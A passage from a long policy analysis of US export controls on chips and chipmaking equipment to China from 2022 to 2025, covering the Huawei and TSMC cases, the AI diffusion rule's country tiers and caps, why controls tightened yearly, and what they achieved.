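Patel thought this was based on a misunderstanding of how a fab works. The owner buys and installs the machines first, so most of the restricted equipment is already inside by the time the fab makes an advanced chip. Allen compared BIS to a criminal court that presumes innocence and suggested that it act more like a counterintelligence service, which can withdraw a suspected spy's security clearance before proving anything.

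If BIS acted on suspicion, it would sometimes cut off a fab that really did make ordinary chips. A new licence exception in the December package might have limited this harm. It let suppliers send older equipment to a listed fab if they gave BIS 45 days' notice, reported each installation and confirmed every year that the fab was not using the equipment for advanced chips. BIS could have listed more of the doubtful fabs and let them buy older equipment on these terms, but at first it made only one organisation eligible.

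Allen's broader complaint was that BIS had claimed enormous legal reach but applied the widest version of it to very few buyers. In comments to the Post, he asked why BIS was "going to these incredible lengths" only to exempt the fabs that mattered.

### The argument over Huawei and the toolmakers

Two American officials told the Post that toolmakers had lobbied Congress and the executive branch to relax the planned controls on fabs linked to Huawei. They said Commerce was receptive, but the White House and the State, Energy and Defense departments objected, and the proposal failed. The administration had reportedly split in a similar way in 2023 over a chip like the A800, when Commerce also wanted the milder option.

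A third official denied that the lobbying had mattered, saying it "was not part of the interagency calculus". All three officials were anonymous. Their accounts could be compatible if lobbying influenced Commerce but the other departments judged Commerce's proposal only on security grounds. Alternatively, the third official may have been defending the process.

The White House did not win everything, however, because pressure from allied governments and American industry had kept several fabs off the list. The Post does not say whether these included any of the Huawei-linked fabs that Commerce had tried to protect, so industry could have lost the argument over those fabs and still gained from the omission of others.

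Raimondo called the package "groundbreaking and sweeping". She also said that "we want American companies to innovate and be successful" and that the controls would not work unless allies supported them. Those concerns were reasonable, but addressing them took months of negotiation, during which Chinese companies kept buying.

### What China bought during the delay

Patel said that China's share of sales at the major equipment companies rose from around 30 percent to the high 40s after October 2022, and reached 49 percent at some of them. Allen estimated that Chinese customers had bought three to five years' worth of equipment. He thought the orders that raised the quarterly share to 49 percent were for machines that fabs intended to use between 2025 and 2027.

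These figures do not isolate the effect of the 2024 talks. China's share had been rising since the first controls, and Patel attributed much of the increase to gaps in the rules. Chinese fabs were also buying many machines for making older chips, which Washington was willing to let them buy. Allen's best evidence for stockpiling came from ASML, which reported that its Chinese customers were struggling to install machines as fast as they bought them. A fab has little commercial reason to buy machines it cannot yet use unless it expects to lose the chance later.

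The administration had accepted some Chinese stockpiling while it waited to secure Dutch and Japanese cooperation. The wait was worthwhile only if the machines the allies agreed to withhold mattered more than those China bought in the meantime, and there are no public figures for comparing the two.

### TSMC's chips for Huawei

In October 2024, news broke that TSMC might have unknowingly made chips for Huawei. The research firm TechInsights had taken apart a Huawei product and found evidence of TSMC's work, according to Welch and Schneider. TSMC had needed a licence to supply Huawei since 2020. At the December CSIS event, Allen called the reports "a five-alarm fire".

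A foundry, or contract chipmaker, knows who placed an order and can examine the design, but the customer may secretly be buying for somebody else. The earlier rules covered sales to Huawei but could not prevent this deception unless the foundry checked who the real buyer was.

Allen asked Buchanan why the December package had done nothing about smuggling or TSMC. Buchanan replied that the package dealt with "a different piece of the problem". He quoted a saying at BIS, "you don't dam half a river", and suggested that the administration might act before it left office. He also said that White House staff took no part in investigations of particular companies.

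BIS published the foundry rule on 16 January 2025. The bureau presented it as a way to help foundries and chip testing and packaging companies comply with the limits on AI chips (BIS, 2025). These companies had to check more carefully before filling an order and needed a licence for more exports to buyers outside a list of trusted ones, according to *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer on the Effective Altruism Forum. BIS also added more suspected Huawei shell companies to the Entity List.

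The rule shifted the burden of proof, so a foundry could no longer rely on an unfamiliar customer's word that an advanced chip was harmless. It also made things harder for honest chip designers that were too new or small to have earned trusted status. BIS used the same document to amend and clarify its December rule, then six weeks old, and gave the public until 14 March to comment.

### From Gulf licences to a worldwide rule

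The 2023 licence requirement for AI chips bound for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) let BIS set terms for large data centres there. In the most prominent case, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, in April 2024. Microsoft had worked out security terms for the deal with the US government, and G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment. By December, the UAE had reportedly received licences for Nvidia chips to use in data centres it was building with Microsoft.

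Demand for such projects was growing. Harithas (2025) argued in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that data centres naturally go where power is cheap and governments offer financial incentives. Those governments might not share Washington's priorities, and the United States could not easily shield them from Chinese influence. Officials feared that China was buying chips through countries like these. Michael Horowitz, a Defense Department official who worked on the AI diffusion rule, told The Wire China that by the end of 2024 both parties regarded diversion to China as the biggest risk.

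Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that he worried less about chips leaving the Middle East than about Chinese companies using them there over the internet. Customs checks cannot stop remote use, so the government would need to set conditions on how data centres operate and whom they serve.

Officials also wanted to keep the most important data centres at home. Buchanan said at CSIS that the United States had regretted sending chip manufacturing overseas. In its announcement, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the White House said that the country should not "offshore" AI, but that the world's AI should run on "American rails".

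### Tiers, caps and conditions

BIS released the AI diffusion rule on 13 January 2025. It divided the world into three groups:

| Group | Examples | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | No cap |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Mexico, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, UAE | Capped, with more for approved buyers |
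| Countries under a US arms embargo | China, Iran, Russia | Almost none |

The examples come from Nover's *Biden has one week left. His chip war with China isn’t done* and Combs's *'Nvidia has done just fine'* (2025), which lists all 18 partners. Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025) put the number at 20. South Korea and Taiwan were in the top group, trusted to buy AI chips, even though BIS had not trusted them to restrict their own toolmakers six weeks earlier, when it refused them an exemption from its equipment rule.

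BIS measured the caps in total processing performance, the same unit as in its 2023 chip rule. Each country in the middle group could receive 790 million through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the basic cap was equal to about 50,000 of them:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000

Orders of up to about 1,700 such chips a year for each buyer did not count towards the cap. Companies that wanted to build on a larger scale could apply for approved status. Estevez said a vetted company in a country that had an agreement with Washington "could get a hell of a lot of chips". The large American cloud companies had separate rules. In return for approval, the data centre had to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and remote access.

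The rule therefore used a shortage of chips to give companies a reason to seek approval. A company that needed only a few chips could avoid most of the paperwork, but one planning a very large data centre had to accept the security terms or build elsewhere.

BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* also required licences to export the weights of certain advanced AI models, which the chip rules had never covered. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without training it again. The control applied only to "closed" models, whose developers do not publish the weights.

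### Who wrote it and why it came so late

The rule had no publicly acknowledged main author. BIS issued it, Horowitz worked on it from the Pentagon, and Buchanan defended it after leaving the White House. The law firm Gibson Dunn called it the product of a broad process involving several agencies in *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025). Estevez, who headed BIS, said he "wasn't a big fan of some of the factors in that rule", so it probably reflected compromises that even its sponsors disliked.

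Officials were working on the policy well before January. On 9 December, Allen asked Buchanan how the government should decide who could buy American chips for data centres abroad. Buchanan said there would be "more to say" and mentioned where the chips were going, who would use them and how many there would be. These became the main elements of the rule. The Wire China reported that officials "rushed out" the framework as their fears about third countries grew.

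Some observers suspected a political motive. Jeremy Mark of the Atlantic Council told Nover that it was unclear how much the White House wanted to present Trump with a fait accompli. An official quoted in The Wire China's *Biden's Legacy on U.S.-China Tech Competition and the Challenges Facing Trump* compared the administration's parting action to throwing a "grenade over your shoulder".

The timetable is partial evidence against this suspicion. BIS gave exporters 120 days before they had to comply with most of the rule, so Trump's officials had until 15 May to change or withdraw it. But they had to act to stop it from binding companies on that date, and Biden's officials would never have to run the system they had designed.

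### The case for the rule and the case against it

The basic problem, Horowitz told The Wire China, is that the more American technology there is around the world, the likelier some of it is to reach China, but tighter U.S. restrictions on sales create more room for Chinese suppliers.

Nvidia denied that the rule would bring any security benefit. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret and without proper legislative review". The objection about legislative review is weak, since Congress had already given the executive branch this authority in 2018. Finkle had a stronger case on secrecy, because BIS again used an interim final rule when it had less need for surprise, having given buyers four months to place orders. The official record in BIS (2025) shows 67 public comments.

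Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at CSET, thought the rule might make smuggling harder, but he was more concerned about allies outside the top group. Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in that group, and the European Commission objected to the restrictions on the others. Poland and Greece belonged to NATO but faced the same basic cap as countries with no American alliance. UAE officials raised the rule with the Trump White House in March 2025, according to Combs.

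Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group told Nover that data centres in more than 100 countries would need licences, even if American cloud companies owned and ran them. She thought this burden could discourage governments from buying American products. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, warned that China would spread its own AI technology in these markets over time, as it had done with 5G telecoms equipment.

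Buchanan answered in April 2025 that the United States and its allies had an extraordinary advantage in computing power and should be careful where they sent it. He also said that Nvidia had "done just fine" under the controls. That answers a complaint about revenue, but not Smith's warning about who would supply the countries that could not get enough American chips.

Much therefore depended on whether China had chips to sell. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told lawmakers that China could make only about 200,000 advanced chips that year, far fewer than its own companies wanted. Even if each had matched an H100, the total would have equalled the basic caps of just four countries. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, criticised the Biden rules for assuming that China would have too few chips to export. Lutnick's figure supports that assumption for 2025, but a country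 choosing its suppliers for the next decade might expect Chinese output to grow.

Estevez defended the method more than the details. In his view, the rule's main purpose in places like the Middle East was to make buyers protect their data centres, not to reduce the number of chips they got. "To me, that's still good policy," he said. His account fairly describes the provisions for approved companies, but less so those for buyers without approval, which faced a limit on how many chips they could buy.

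### Its legal status after May 2025

Sacks wrote on X in May 2025 that the rule "must go", but agreed that the government should take "aggressive steps" against diversion to China. Five days later the Commerce Department announced that it had rescinded the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce it and said it would publish a formal notice of the rescission and, later, a replacement rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The announcement came just before exporters would have had to comply, so the main requirements never took practical effect.

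AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, describes the rule as "now defunct". Estevez disagreed in 2026. "The administration did not scrap the rule," he told The Wire China. "They just announced they weren't going to enforce it. It's still on the books." The descriptions differ because an announcement can stop enforcement immediately, but BIS has to publish another rule in the Federal Register to remove the text from its regulations. By Estevez's account, it had not done so. Meanwhile, the Trump administration negotiated chip sales separately with the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Estevez said he had no problem with those deals if they contained rules on physical security, cybersecurity and remote access.

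## Why the controls were tightened about once a year

BIS released its three main packages of chip controls on 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. The second came 375 days after the first, and the third 412 days after the second. The two rules of January 2025 came much sooner, probably because the administration was about to leave office.

BIS also made smaller changes between the main rounds. GAO found that these began shortly after the first rule and continued through September 2024. Some of them defined terms or announced briefings for exporters, and others adjusted technical specifications. A new round could also loosen a control. In October 2023, BIS said it would presume approval for some sales to Chinese chip factories if a foreign product outside American jurisdiction did the same job.

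### Whether officials planned it

Chivvis and Hsia write that Biden's officials decided to update the controls "gradually and annually" instead of setting static restrictions. They link this to industry lobbying and arguments within the government before October 2022, which led to a more cautious rollout. But their only source for the decision is a September 2025 interview with one former senior White House official. In October 2022 Estevez promised clarifications and BIS asked for comments on its chip limits, but neither step committed the bureau to new controls every year.

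In 2023, two weeks before the second round of controls, *US warned China to expect updated export curbs this month* (Freifeld and Alper, 2023) quoted a US official who said the administration had chosen a date near the anniversary of the first round partly "to establish a clear cadence". When BIS released the rules, Raimondo told reporters that the administration would update them "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes*. She said this would help the rules keep up with innovation and attempts to get around them.

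Officials seem to have aimed first for the summer of 2023, not the anniversary. In late June, Bloomberg Law's *US Is Planning New AI Chip Export Controls Aimed at Nvidia* (2023) reported that the proposal would come in July. Two sources also told Malay Mail (2023) that it would come in late July, though one warned that American actions involving China are often delayed. On 29 September, the official who spoke of a cadence said the technical work was still unfinished. Officials may have seen the anniversary as useful only after they missed the summer.

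Later statements were less specific. When reporters in Manila asked Raimondo in March 2024 whether she would widen the controls, she said, "We look at this every single day" (Gomez 2024, *‘We look at this every day’*). BIS officials told GAO that they planned "periodic updates as needed". The third round came eight weeks after the anniversary of the first. Officials clearly meant to keep revising the controls, but the second round is the only one whose date was demonstrably influenced by a yearly schedule.

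### Limits that age and companies that adapt

A fixed limit leaves China further behind as American chips improve, so faster chips do not by themselves require a stricter rule. BIS kept the main computing limit at 4,800 in both later rounds.

In 2022 officials wanted a rule in place before Chinese companies could buy the H100. According to Chivvis and Hsia, they also expected that large groups of older chips would soon match the computing power of advanced ones for training AI models. By 2024 memory had become a bottleneck. CSIS puts conventional memory at about 25 gigabytes per second and high-bandwidth memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, more than 130 times as fast. That helps explain why BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, but not why it waited until then.

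The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made more of its changes in response to workarounds. Officials told reporters that the October 2023 rules would cover Nvidia's A800 and H800, and Raimondo said in the BIS announcement that the rules would "further shut off pathways to evade our restrictions". In 2024 the workarounds had less to do with chip design. American toolmakers could supply Chinese fabs from factories abroad, SMIC had linked restricted and unrestricted buildings, and smugglers were selling chips in bulk. CSIS cites investigations that found orders of more than $100 million, some for whole servers. BIS responded in December with eight new warning signs for exporters to check.

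CSIS sorts the weaknesses of the 2022 rule into technical mistakes, legal avoidance and illegal evasion, and argues that all of them reappeared in new forms after BIS revised the rule. This would give officials a reason to tighten the controls again, but not on any particular date. For example, Nvidia sold the A800 for most of a year before BIS restricted it.

### Comments, waivers and allied talks

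BIS issued the controls as interim final rules, so it received most outside criticism after publishing them. GAO reports that BIS answered some comments on the 2022 rule in the October 2023 rules, a main round of tightening, and some comments on the 2023 rules in a smaller correction in April 2024.

Many of these changes helped exporters. Commenters had said that checking which products fell under the 2022 rule was "burdensome and possibly unimplementable", so BIS marked nine existing categories that could contain restricted chips. It also dropped a control on a machine that deposits thin layers of cobalt, after commenters pointed out that the control was not limited to advanced chip production. The comments made some revision necessary but did not create the demand for stricter limits.

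The one-year permissions for South Korean and Taiwanese fabs in China were due to expire in October 2023, so officials had to decide what to do about them at about the time of the second round. No official cites this deadline as a reason for the round's date. An expiring permission is an even less likely cause of the third round, since the temporary licence that BIS created for some equipment suppliers in 2023 ran until the end of 2025.

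Negotiations with allies had a clearer effect. BIS acted in October 2022 without waiting for the Netherlands and Japan, and a year later it was partly catching up with them. Axios' *Biden's team to announce new export limits on AI chips to China* (2023) reported that the new equipment restrictions would bring the United States into line with Dutch and Japanese rules. BIS also claimed jurisdiction over certain foreign lithography machines with any American content, unless the exporting country already controlled them. BIS needed to know what the Dutch and Japanese controls covered before it could sensibly write that exception.

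In 2024, talks with the same two governments lasted for months, and the administration held back its equipment rule while they continued. This is the best-documented reason the third round came in December rather than October.

### What Congress demanded

Days before the first rule came out, McCaul promised a 90-day review of BIS if Republicans won the House, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Foreign Affairs to Initiate Oversight Review of BIS* (2022). He opened it in January 2023, after taking over the House Foreign Affairs Committee. C4ISRNET's *GOP pushes tougher China dual use sanctions, cites lax enforcement* (2023) reported that congressional staff were considering changes ranging from public reporting requirements to moving the bureau to the Pentagon. BIS therefore had a strong interest in looking firm that year.

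The review took more than ten months. McCaul published the 61-page report on 7 December 2023, seven weeks after the second round of controls, so the published findings cannot have caused that round. Bloomberg Law's *Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023) reported that he accused BIS of approving sensitive exports too readily, favouring companies' business interests and being reluctant to punish violations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS* (2023) described a "virtually unrestricted flow" of American technology to companies controlled by the Chinese Communist Party.

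McCaul's criticism covered the bureau's whole record on licences and enforcement, not just AI chips. He welcomed the October 2023 chip rules, saying they "move the ball forward", and asked for "continued vigilance" against workarounds.

Lawmakers also had some control over the bureau's budget. When Raimondo asked for more money for BIS in December 2023, McCaul and two other senior Republicans told Commerce to strengthen the controls first, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Gallagher, Stefanik, McCaul call on Commerce to strengthen export controls* (2023). This may have added to the pressure for the third round a year later. Lawmakers had also urged BIS to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips through cloud services, but in October 2023 the bureau only asked for comments on the idea.

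Some of the pressure to tighten the controls came from inside the administration. In an interview for *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of export controls, one former Biden official recalled fighting daily "to restrict the size of the yard". The official said the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies were pushing for broader restrictions. That fits the accounts of 2022 and 2023, in which other departments wanted to go further than Commerce.

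### Huawei's phone

At the end of August 2023, while Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. SMIC had gone well past the 2022 rule's threshold for logic chips by exposing each layer several times, as TSMC had in its early 7-nanometre production. Raimondo said she was "upset" by the timing, according to The Standard's *US warned China of revised chip rules*.

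The administration was already working on the October 2023 rules when the phone came out seven weeks before them. Bloomberg had reported in June that the administration was planning to tighten the limits and had the A800 in mind, and by August officials had been arguing over the new chip threshold for months. The phone may have made a mild rule harder to defend.

This explanation fits the third round better. In December 2024 BIS added machines used for the repeated-exposure technique and restricted more suppliers linked to Huawei. By then, as Stars and Stripes put it, the company had "come roaring back" from the first Trump administration's restrictions. In October 2022 Estevez had doubted that Chinese fabs could use the technique at scale, but Huawei's phone showed that they could do more with older machines than he had expected.

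### The diplomatic calendar

Biden met Xi Jinping in person three times as president, each time in November. All three main rounds of controls came within six weeks of one of these meetings.

| Rules released | Meeting | Days between them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 October 2022 | Bali, 14 November 2022 | 38 before |
| 17 October 2023 | Woodside, California, 15 November 2023 | 29 before |
| 2 December 2024 | Lima, 16 November 2024 | 16 after |

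No account describes officials changing the date of the first rule to suit the Bali meeting. According to Chivvis and Hsia, NSC officials knew that cutting off chips would further damage relations with Beijing but thought slowing China's progress was more important.

The best-documented delay came in early 2023 and did not involve the main chip rules. After a Chinese spy balloon drifted over the United States, Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing, and the American military shot the balloon down on 4 February. Two days later Rick Waters, who ran the State Department's China policy office, told staff by email that Blinken's guidance was "to push non-balloon actions to the right", meaning to delay them. Martina (2023) quoted the email in *Why the US delayed China sanctions after shooting down a spy balloon* and spoke to four people with direct knowledge of the policy.

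The delayed actions included a BIS plan to revoke licences for sales to Huawei, including licences for less sensitive technology. Martina's sources said that Defense and Energy were ready to support the plan in late February, but that Deputy Secretary of State Wendy Sherman did not support it because her department wanted to reschedule Blinken's trip. One source said the rule "has been written". A State Department official denied that Sherman had called Commerce to delay any action on Huawei.

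McCaul (2023) quoted the Waters email in a letter to Blinken and complained of the department's "weakness and passivity". Kendler then told a Senate committee, "we do not have a draft rule in place at this time", according to *Hagerty Asks Why Biden Administration Is Delaying Expanded Export Controls on Huawei* (2023), published by Senator Hagerty's office. Her answer and the anonymous account could both be true if officials had dropped an earlier draft, or if she did not count text that the departments had never approved. Neither possibility has been confirmed.

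Blinken finally went to Beijing in June 2023, followed by Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen in July and Raimondo in late August. Fox Business's *US weighs new restrictions on AI chip exports to China* cites a June Wall Street Journal report in which unnamed people said the administration might restrict cloud services for Chinese AI companies but would probably wait until Yellen had returned. The chip rules also missed their expected July date, but nobody has produced an email like Waters's showing that the visits caused the delay. Unfinished technical work could explain it equally well.

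Before Raimondo's trip, some senators worried that she might bargain over the export controls. In August Senator Hagerty's office (2023) published a letter urging her to say publicly, before she left, that the controls were "non-negotiable". The trip led to a regular dialogue with Chinese officials on export controls.

The evidence is firmer for October. Freifeld and Alper's sources said officials wanted to avoid publishing the rules just before the Woodside meeting, in case Xi stayed away. They said that if the rules were not ready by early October, officials would probably hold them until after Xi had left. Axios separately reported that Biden's team was wary of unwelcome announcements just before a high-profile visit, and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, was due in Washington within weeks. Officials therefore had a diplomatic deadline as well as a reason to wait, and they released the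 rules ten days before Wang arrived.

They also told Chinese officials in advance that an update was coming. In 2022 they had kept the scale of the first rule secret so that buyers could not stockpile. Peter Harrell, who had left the White House by then, told Freifeld and Alper that he did not know whether a warning had been given, but that one would mark "a bit of an inflection point". A warning made a diplomatic crisis less likely but made it easier for Chinese companies to prepare. Xi came to California for the summit as planned. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* had predicted that the update would not disrupt the summit, because it followed the original intention of the 2022 rule.

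Any link between diplomacy with China and the timing of the December 2024 rules is only an inference. BIS released the rules 16 days after the Lima meeting and five days after China freed three Americans in a prisoner swap. Officials could have waited for either event, but no source reports that they did, and the talks with allies are enough to explain the delay. Chivvis and Hsia report that some officials felt freer to act after Kamala Harris lost the presidential election, because they thought Beijing was less likely to retaliate while it prepared for a possible trade war with Trump. One compared the final weeks to "a child pushing buttons in the elevator". This sense of freedom may help explain why so many rules came out at the end, but the official did not mention a particular one.

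### How Western controls grew during the Cold War

*Hard Then, Harder Now* compares the Biden controls with those of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used CoCom to restrict technology sales to the Soviet bloc. American leaders also wanted those restrictions to be narrow, but the study gives three reasons why they expanded:

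- **Civilian and military technology overlapped.** In 1976 the Bucy Report, on which the Pentagon based a list of critical technologies, advised controlling the knowledge of how to design and make products, not just the products. Civilian factories relied on much of the same knowledge.
- **Washington used controls to punish Soviet behaviour.** After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States pressed its partners to tighten restrictions even on common personal computers.
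- **Domestic politics rewarded caution.** Members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, so officials preferred to control too much. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on restricting computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

The first reason fits the Biden controls well. BIS repeatedly cited China's policy of military-civil fusion to explain why it could not restrict only military customers. It also extended its controls from finished chips to the tools and memory needed to make them.

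The second fits less well. The balloon crisis led the administration to add six Chinese aerospace companies to the Entity List, but it also led the State Department to delay the stricter Huawei rules. Domestic politics resembled the Cold War more closely. Republicans accused the administration of leaving loopholes, though it is hard to connect their complaints to specific provisions.

CoCom's history also shows that controls do not always grow. During the 1960s its members settled on a narrow embargo, which worked reasonably well, according to the study. When relations with Moscow improved in the 1970s, governments granted thousands of exceptions a year. The comparison helps explain why officials kept finding more to control after 2022, but not why they tightened the rules about once a year.

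### One broad rule or several narrow ones

Some critics wanted Washington to start with much wider restrictions. Marco Rubio, then a Republican senator, called the Biden system "porous and ineffective" and wanted BIS to presume denial for any export of critical technology to anyone in China. Allen instead complained that Washington had announced a cut-off and then left large gaps in it.

BIS also had a less sweeping alternative than Rubio's, which was to close the foreseeable gaps in October 2022 by limiting computing power regardless of interconnect speed and restricting high-bandwidth memory. Chinese companies would have been unable to buy the A800 or the H800, and would have lost two years of legal memory purchases.

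Raimondo defended the narrower approach in October 2023, telling reporters, "We don't want to be more restrictive than necessary." *Hard Then, Harder Now* supports part of her case, arguing that selective controls are easier to enforce and that companies and allies are more likely to comply with them. BIS also made the mistake of restricting too much at times. One company told the bureau that its supply chain team had no work because the 2022 rule had put all its exports on hold. A broader rule would probably have caused more unintended harm of this kind. Officials also could not have written every later provision in 2022, because they did not yet know that TSMC might be making chips for Huawei through another customer.

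These arguments are stronger for chipmaking equipment than for AI chips. A broader equipment rule in 2022 would have shifted business to Dutch and Japanese companies before their governments had agreed to any controls. But Nvidia and AMD had no comparable foreign rivals, so the administration could have set a tighter chip limit without waiting for allies. A tighter limit would have reduced American companies' sales and made the argument with Commerce harder. Chivvis and Hsia's account suggests that such resistance is partly why the first round was cautious.

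Frequent updates also helped Chinese buyers prepare, especially as the updates became predictable. Buyers learned from each rule what Washington wanted to deny them and what its gaps still let them order. After the June 2023 news reports, they had almost 16 weeks to buy A800s before BIS released the new limits. Once Raimondo promised revisions at least annually, any company in China that depended on a permitted American product had a reason to stockpile it. Narrow rules work best if officials can fix gaps quickly, and yearly updates were slow for the chip trade.

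The table rates the evidence that each cause influenced the content or timing of a round of controls. "Strong" means the rule itself, officials at the time or several consistent accounts support the link. "Weak" means the link rests on timing, general pressure or a single later recollection.

| Possible cause | October 2022 | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for yearly updates | Weak | Strong | Weak |
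| Advances in chips and memory | Strong | Weak | Strong |
| Companies working around limits | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Public comments on the previous rule | No evidence | Strong | No evidence |
| Expiring waivers | No evidence | Weak | No evidence |
| Talks with allies | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| Pressure from Congress | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Chinese advances in chipmaking | Weak | Weak | Strong |
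| Meetings and visits with China | No evidence | Strong | Weak |

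## What the controls achieved and how long they lasted

Sullivan wanted "as large of a lead as possible", and Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that the goal had been "as big a gap as we could" sustain. Neither set a target, so nobody can say precisely whether the controls achieved their goal. By late 2026 the American lead in computing power was very large, but the lead in AI models was much smaller.

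### China's share of AI computing power

The research organisation Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share had been falling and was smaller than that of any one of the largest American cloud companies. The estimate includes Huawei's chips but not smuggled ones, according to *AI Chip Owners*. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used customs records in October 2026 to estimate that, since 2022, 72 percent of chips had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

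Chinese companies also use chips that they neither own nor import. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts smuggled and rented chips as well as legally purchased and Chinese-made ones.

| Estimate | What it counts | China's share of the world total |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | Chips that Chinese companies own, except smuggled ones | Just over 5 percent |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022 | About 10 percent |
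| ChinaTalk | Chips that Chinese companies can use, including smuggled and rented ones | About an eighth |

ChinaTalk's total is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s, but the true figure could plausibly be between 1.8 million and 4.8 million. Rented chips account for much of the uncertainty. The blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts them at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most Chinese companies could be renting, and they may rent far less.

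All three estimates show a wide American lead, but they cannot show how much of it the controls created. American companies were buying chips so fast that China's share would have fallen even if Chinese purchases had kept growing. Those purchases did keep growing for a time. Nvidia's recalculated figures show that its sales to customers with headquarters in China doubled in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Chinese companies would surely have bought more without the controls, but no one can know whether they would have kept pace with American spending.

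There is less evidence on China's ability to make its own chips. Estevez said in 2026 that China had not caught up in advanced chips and was "definitely not" level in equipment. Its developers had to combine more chips that were weaker and had poorer software, which used more power and cost more. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Huawei can produce only 250,000 to 300,000 of its leading AI chips in 2026 because China makes too little high-bandwidth memory, although SMIC could supply enough processors.

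An investor's estimate is weak evidence, though this one is not far from the 200,000 that Lutnick gave for all of China in 2025. If it is right, the December 2024 memory control restricted Huawei more than the older equipment controls did, and SMIC had managed to do much of what those equipment controls were meant to prevent.

### The gap between the models

Bloomberg's research arm put the performance gap between leading American and Chinese models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the Chinese state newspaper China Daily gave a figure of around 3 percent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

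These percentages measure how well finished models perform, but not how many people a company can serve or how many experiments it can run, both of which also take chips. Sullivan made the point about serving people in January 2026, when he told The Verge that China had struggled to build data centres abroad because it could not make enough chips for them.

Chinese models drew closer to American ones even as China's share of computing power fell, although the people who designed the controls had assumed that a country short of chips would fall behind. Computing power may matter less than they thought, at least for companies that are following a leader. Bloomberg's analysts said that American developers spend heavily on Nvidia chips to maximize performance, while Chinese developers work more efficiently and may give up some performance. Chinese developers may have learned to work this way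 because chips were scarce.

The gap might also have closed sooner without the controls. Chinese developers could legally buy the H800 for a year and the H20 for longer, and they could rent better chips overseas. Their progress is therefore a poor test of what a tighter policy would have done.

### What Raimondo, Estevez and Sullivan concluded

In December 2024, the month BIS released its third package, Commerce Secretary Raimondo said that trying to hold China back was "a fool's errand". Taken literally, she was saying that the purpose of her department's rules was futile.

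Estevez gave The Wire China a milder interpretation, saying that he and Raimondo believed there was "a time limit on how good these controls are going to be", because China would spend heavily on ways around them and some would work. On this view, a control is useful until China can make something as good, and then the government should drop it. The United States has to use that time to improve its own technology or be "caught flat footed".

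Estevez's explanation fits Raimondo's other description of the controls as speed bumps. But he was explaining an embarrassing remark by his former boss, and he may have made her views sound closer to his than they were.

Estevez's standard is also easier to meet than Sullivan's. He said officials recognised that "there would not be a huge gap", because China had good engineers and plenty of money. If the aim was only to slow China down, a gap of a few percent between models does not show that the controls failed.

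Sullivan has defended the controls more forcefully. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that many people in the West took as proof that the controls had failed. Sullivan told The Verge that this was "nonsense" and that the Chinese government had helped hype the release so that Americans would give up on the policy. He pointed out that DeepSeek's chief executive had repeatedly named chips as the company's main constraint. He thought the episode strengthened the case for controls, and in some instances for wider ones.

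The chief executive's statements are good evidence that the controls hurt, although a company that wants more chips has a reason to complain about the shortage. The statements do not fully refute the critics, because a developer can be short of chips and still produce a model good enough to worry its American rivals. Sullivan offered no evidence in the interview for the Chinese government's role.

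In April 2026 Huawei said DeepSeek's latest model had been adapted to run on Huawei's chips. Estevez replied that this had more to do with running a finished model than with the harder job of training one. Some reports suggested DeepSeek had trained the model on restricted Nvidia chips, according to The Wire China.

### Staffing and smuggling

BIS grew while it was writing these rules, but much of the new money went to other work. Its funding roughly doubled between the 2013 and 2024 fiscal years, rising by $97 million, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2025). Congress provided about 60 percent of the increase in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent that money mainly on controls against Russia and a new office for the security of communications technology supply chains.

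BIS had last planned its workforce as a whole in 2016, six years before the first chip rule. GAO also found that Defense, Energy and State could not easily see all the information about the licence applications they reviewed, and that BIS sometimes removed agreed conditions from licences without consulting the three departments. BIS answered that those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard provisions. Commerce accepted GAO's four recommendations in 2025, but in December of that year it said it did not plan to respond to them further.

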